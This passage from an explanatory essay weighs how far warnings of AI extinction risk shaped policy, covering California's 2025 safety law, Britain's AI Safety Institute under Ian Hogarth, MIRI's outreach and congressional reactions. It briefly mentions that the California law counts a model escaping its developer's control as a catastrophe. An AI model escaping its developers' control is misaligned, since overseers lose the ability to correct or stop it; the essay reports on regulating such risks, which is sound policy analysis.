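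The best-documented link between people who warn of extinction and a law is in California, though that link is lobbying. The Center for AI Safety's political arm officially sponsored a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a narrower bill by Wiener became law in September 2025. It requires the biggest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and its definition of a catastrophe includes some cases in which a model escapes its developer's control.

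The legislature passed that bill on 13 September 2025, after months of negotiation and three days before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Newsom signed it on 29 September, less than two weeks after the book's publication, but that timing is weak evidence that the book helped.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-wrote an annual report on AI, published an essay in the Financial Times on 13 April 2023 that urged a slowdown in the race to what he called "God-like AI". On 18 June the British government named him chair of its new taskforce on advanced AI models, which had £100 million to spend. The claim that the essay got him the job is an inference from the timing. The government's announcement introduced him as a "tech entrepreneur", and his report and investments would have made him a natural candidate anyway.

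Ministers announced the taskforce's funding only eleven days after the essay appeared, so the essay probably wasn't the reason they created it. Hogarth's views may have had more influence on the taskforce's work. Ministers had first presented it as a way to help Britain build and adopt safe AI. Under Hogarth it concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities, and that November it became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Parliament passed no law to create it, and it began with no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model, but it has lasted as a public body that studies the danger Hogarth had written about.

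Most of the evidence from the US Congress comes from MIRI, an interested party. In a December 2025 appeal for donations, it wrote that "various U.S. Members of Congress" had said that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It named none of them, and politicians tend to be polite to authors they meet. MIRI added that it remained to be seen how much of this would turn into action. Its invitations are easier to check. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, was invited to testify to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that month, and one of its researchers was invited to address the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. These invitations show that governments were willing to listen to MIRI, but not that they would do what it asks.

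Senator Bernie Sanders has come closest to MIRI's demand by proposing legislation to bar AI models that exceed human abilities. Coxon cannot have prompted the proposal, because The Philadelphia Inquirer was already describing it as recent when it reported the resignation, although Lichtenberg lists Sanders's work on a bill to pause AI among the political responses to Coxon. The Inquirer says the proposal echoes the concerns in the July staff letter. Neither the newspaper nor the magazine traces it to a book or an op-ed, and Congress had not passed it by early December.

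Coxon got quick reactions from other politicians. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. A week later Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called for mandatory safeguards and testing, Common Dreams reported. These statements are good evidence that politicians now feel safe talking about the subject. But none of them was a law, and the Trump administration had just persuaded the other G20 members to support guidelines for lighter AI regulation. Trump answered questions about safety by stressing the race with China.

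AI was also a subject in the midterm elections that November, but mostly for other reasons. Two months earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer called it a central issue because people feared that AI was driving up electricity bills and might take their jobs. Candidates could therefore campaign against AI without mentioning extinction, so votes for them are weak evidence that the warnings worked.

The new Congress takes over in January 2027, and any AI bill it passes will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.
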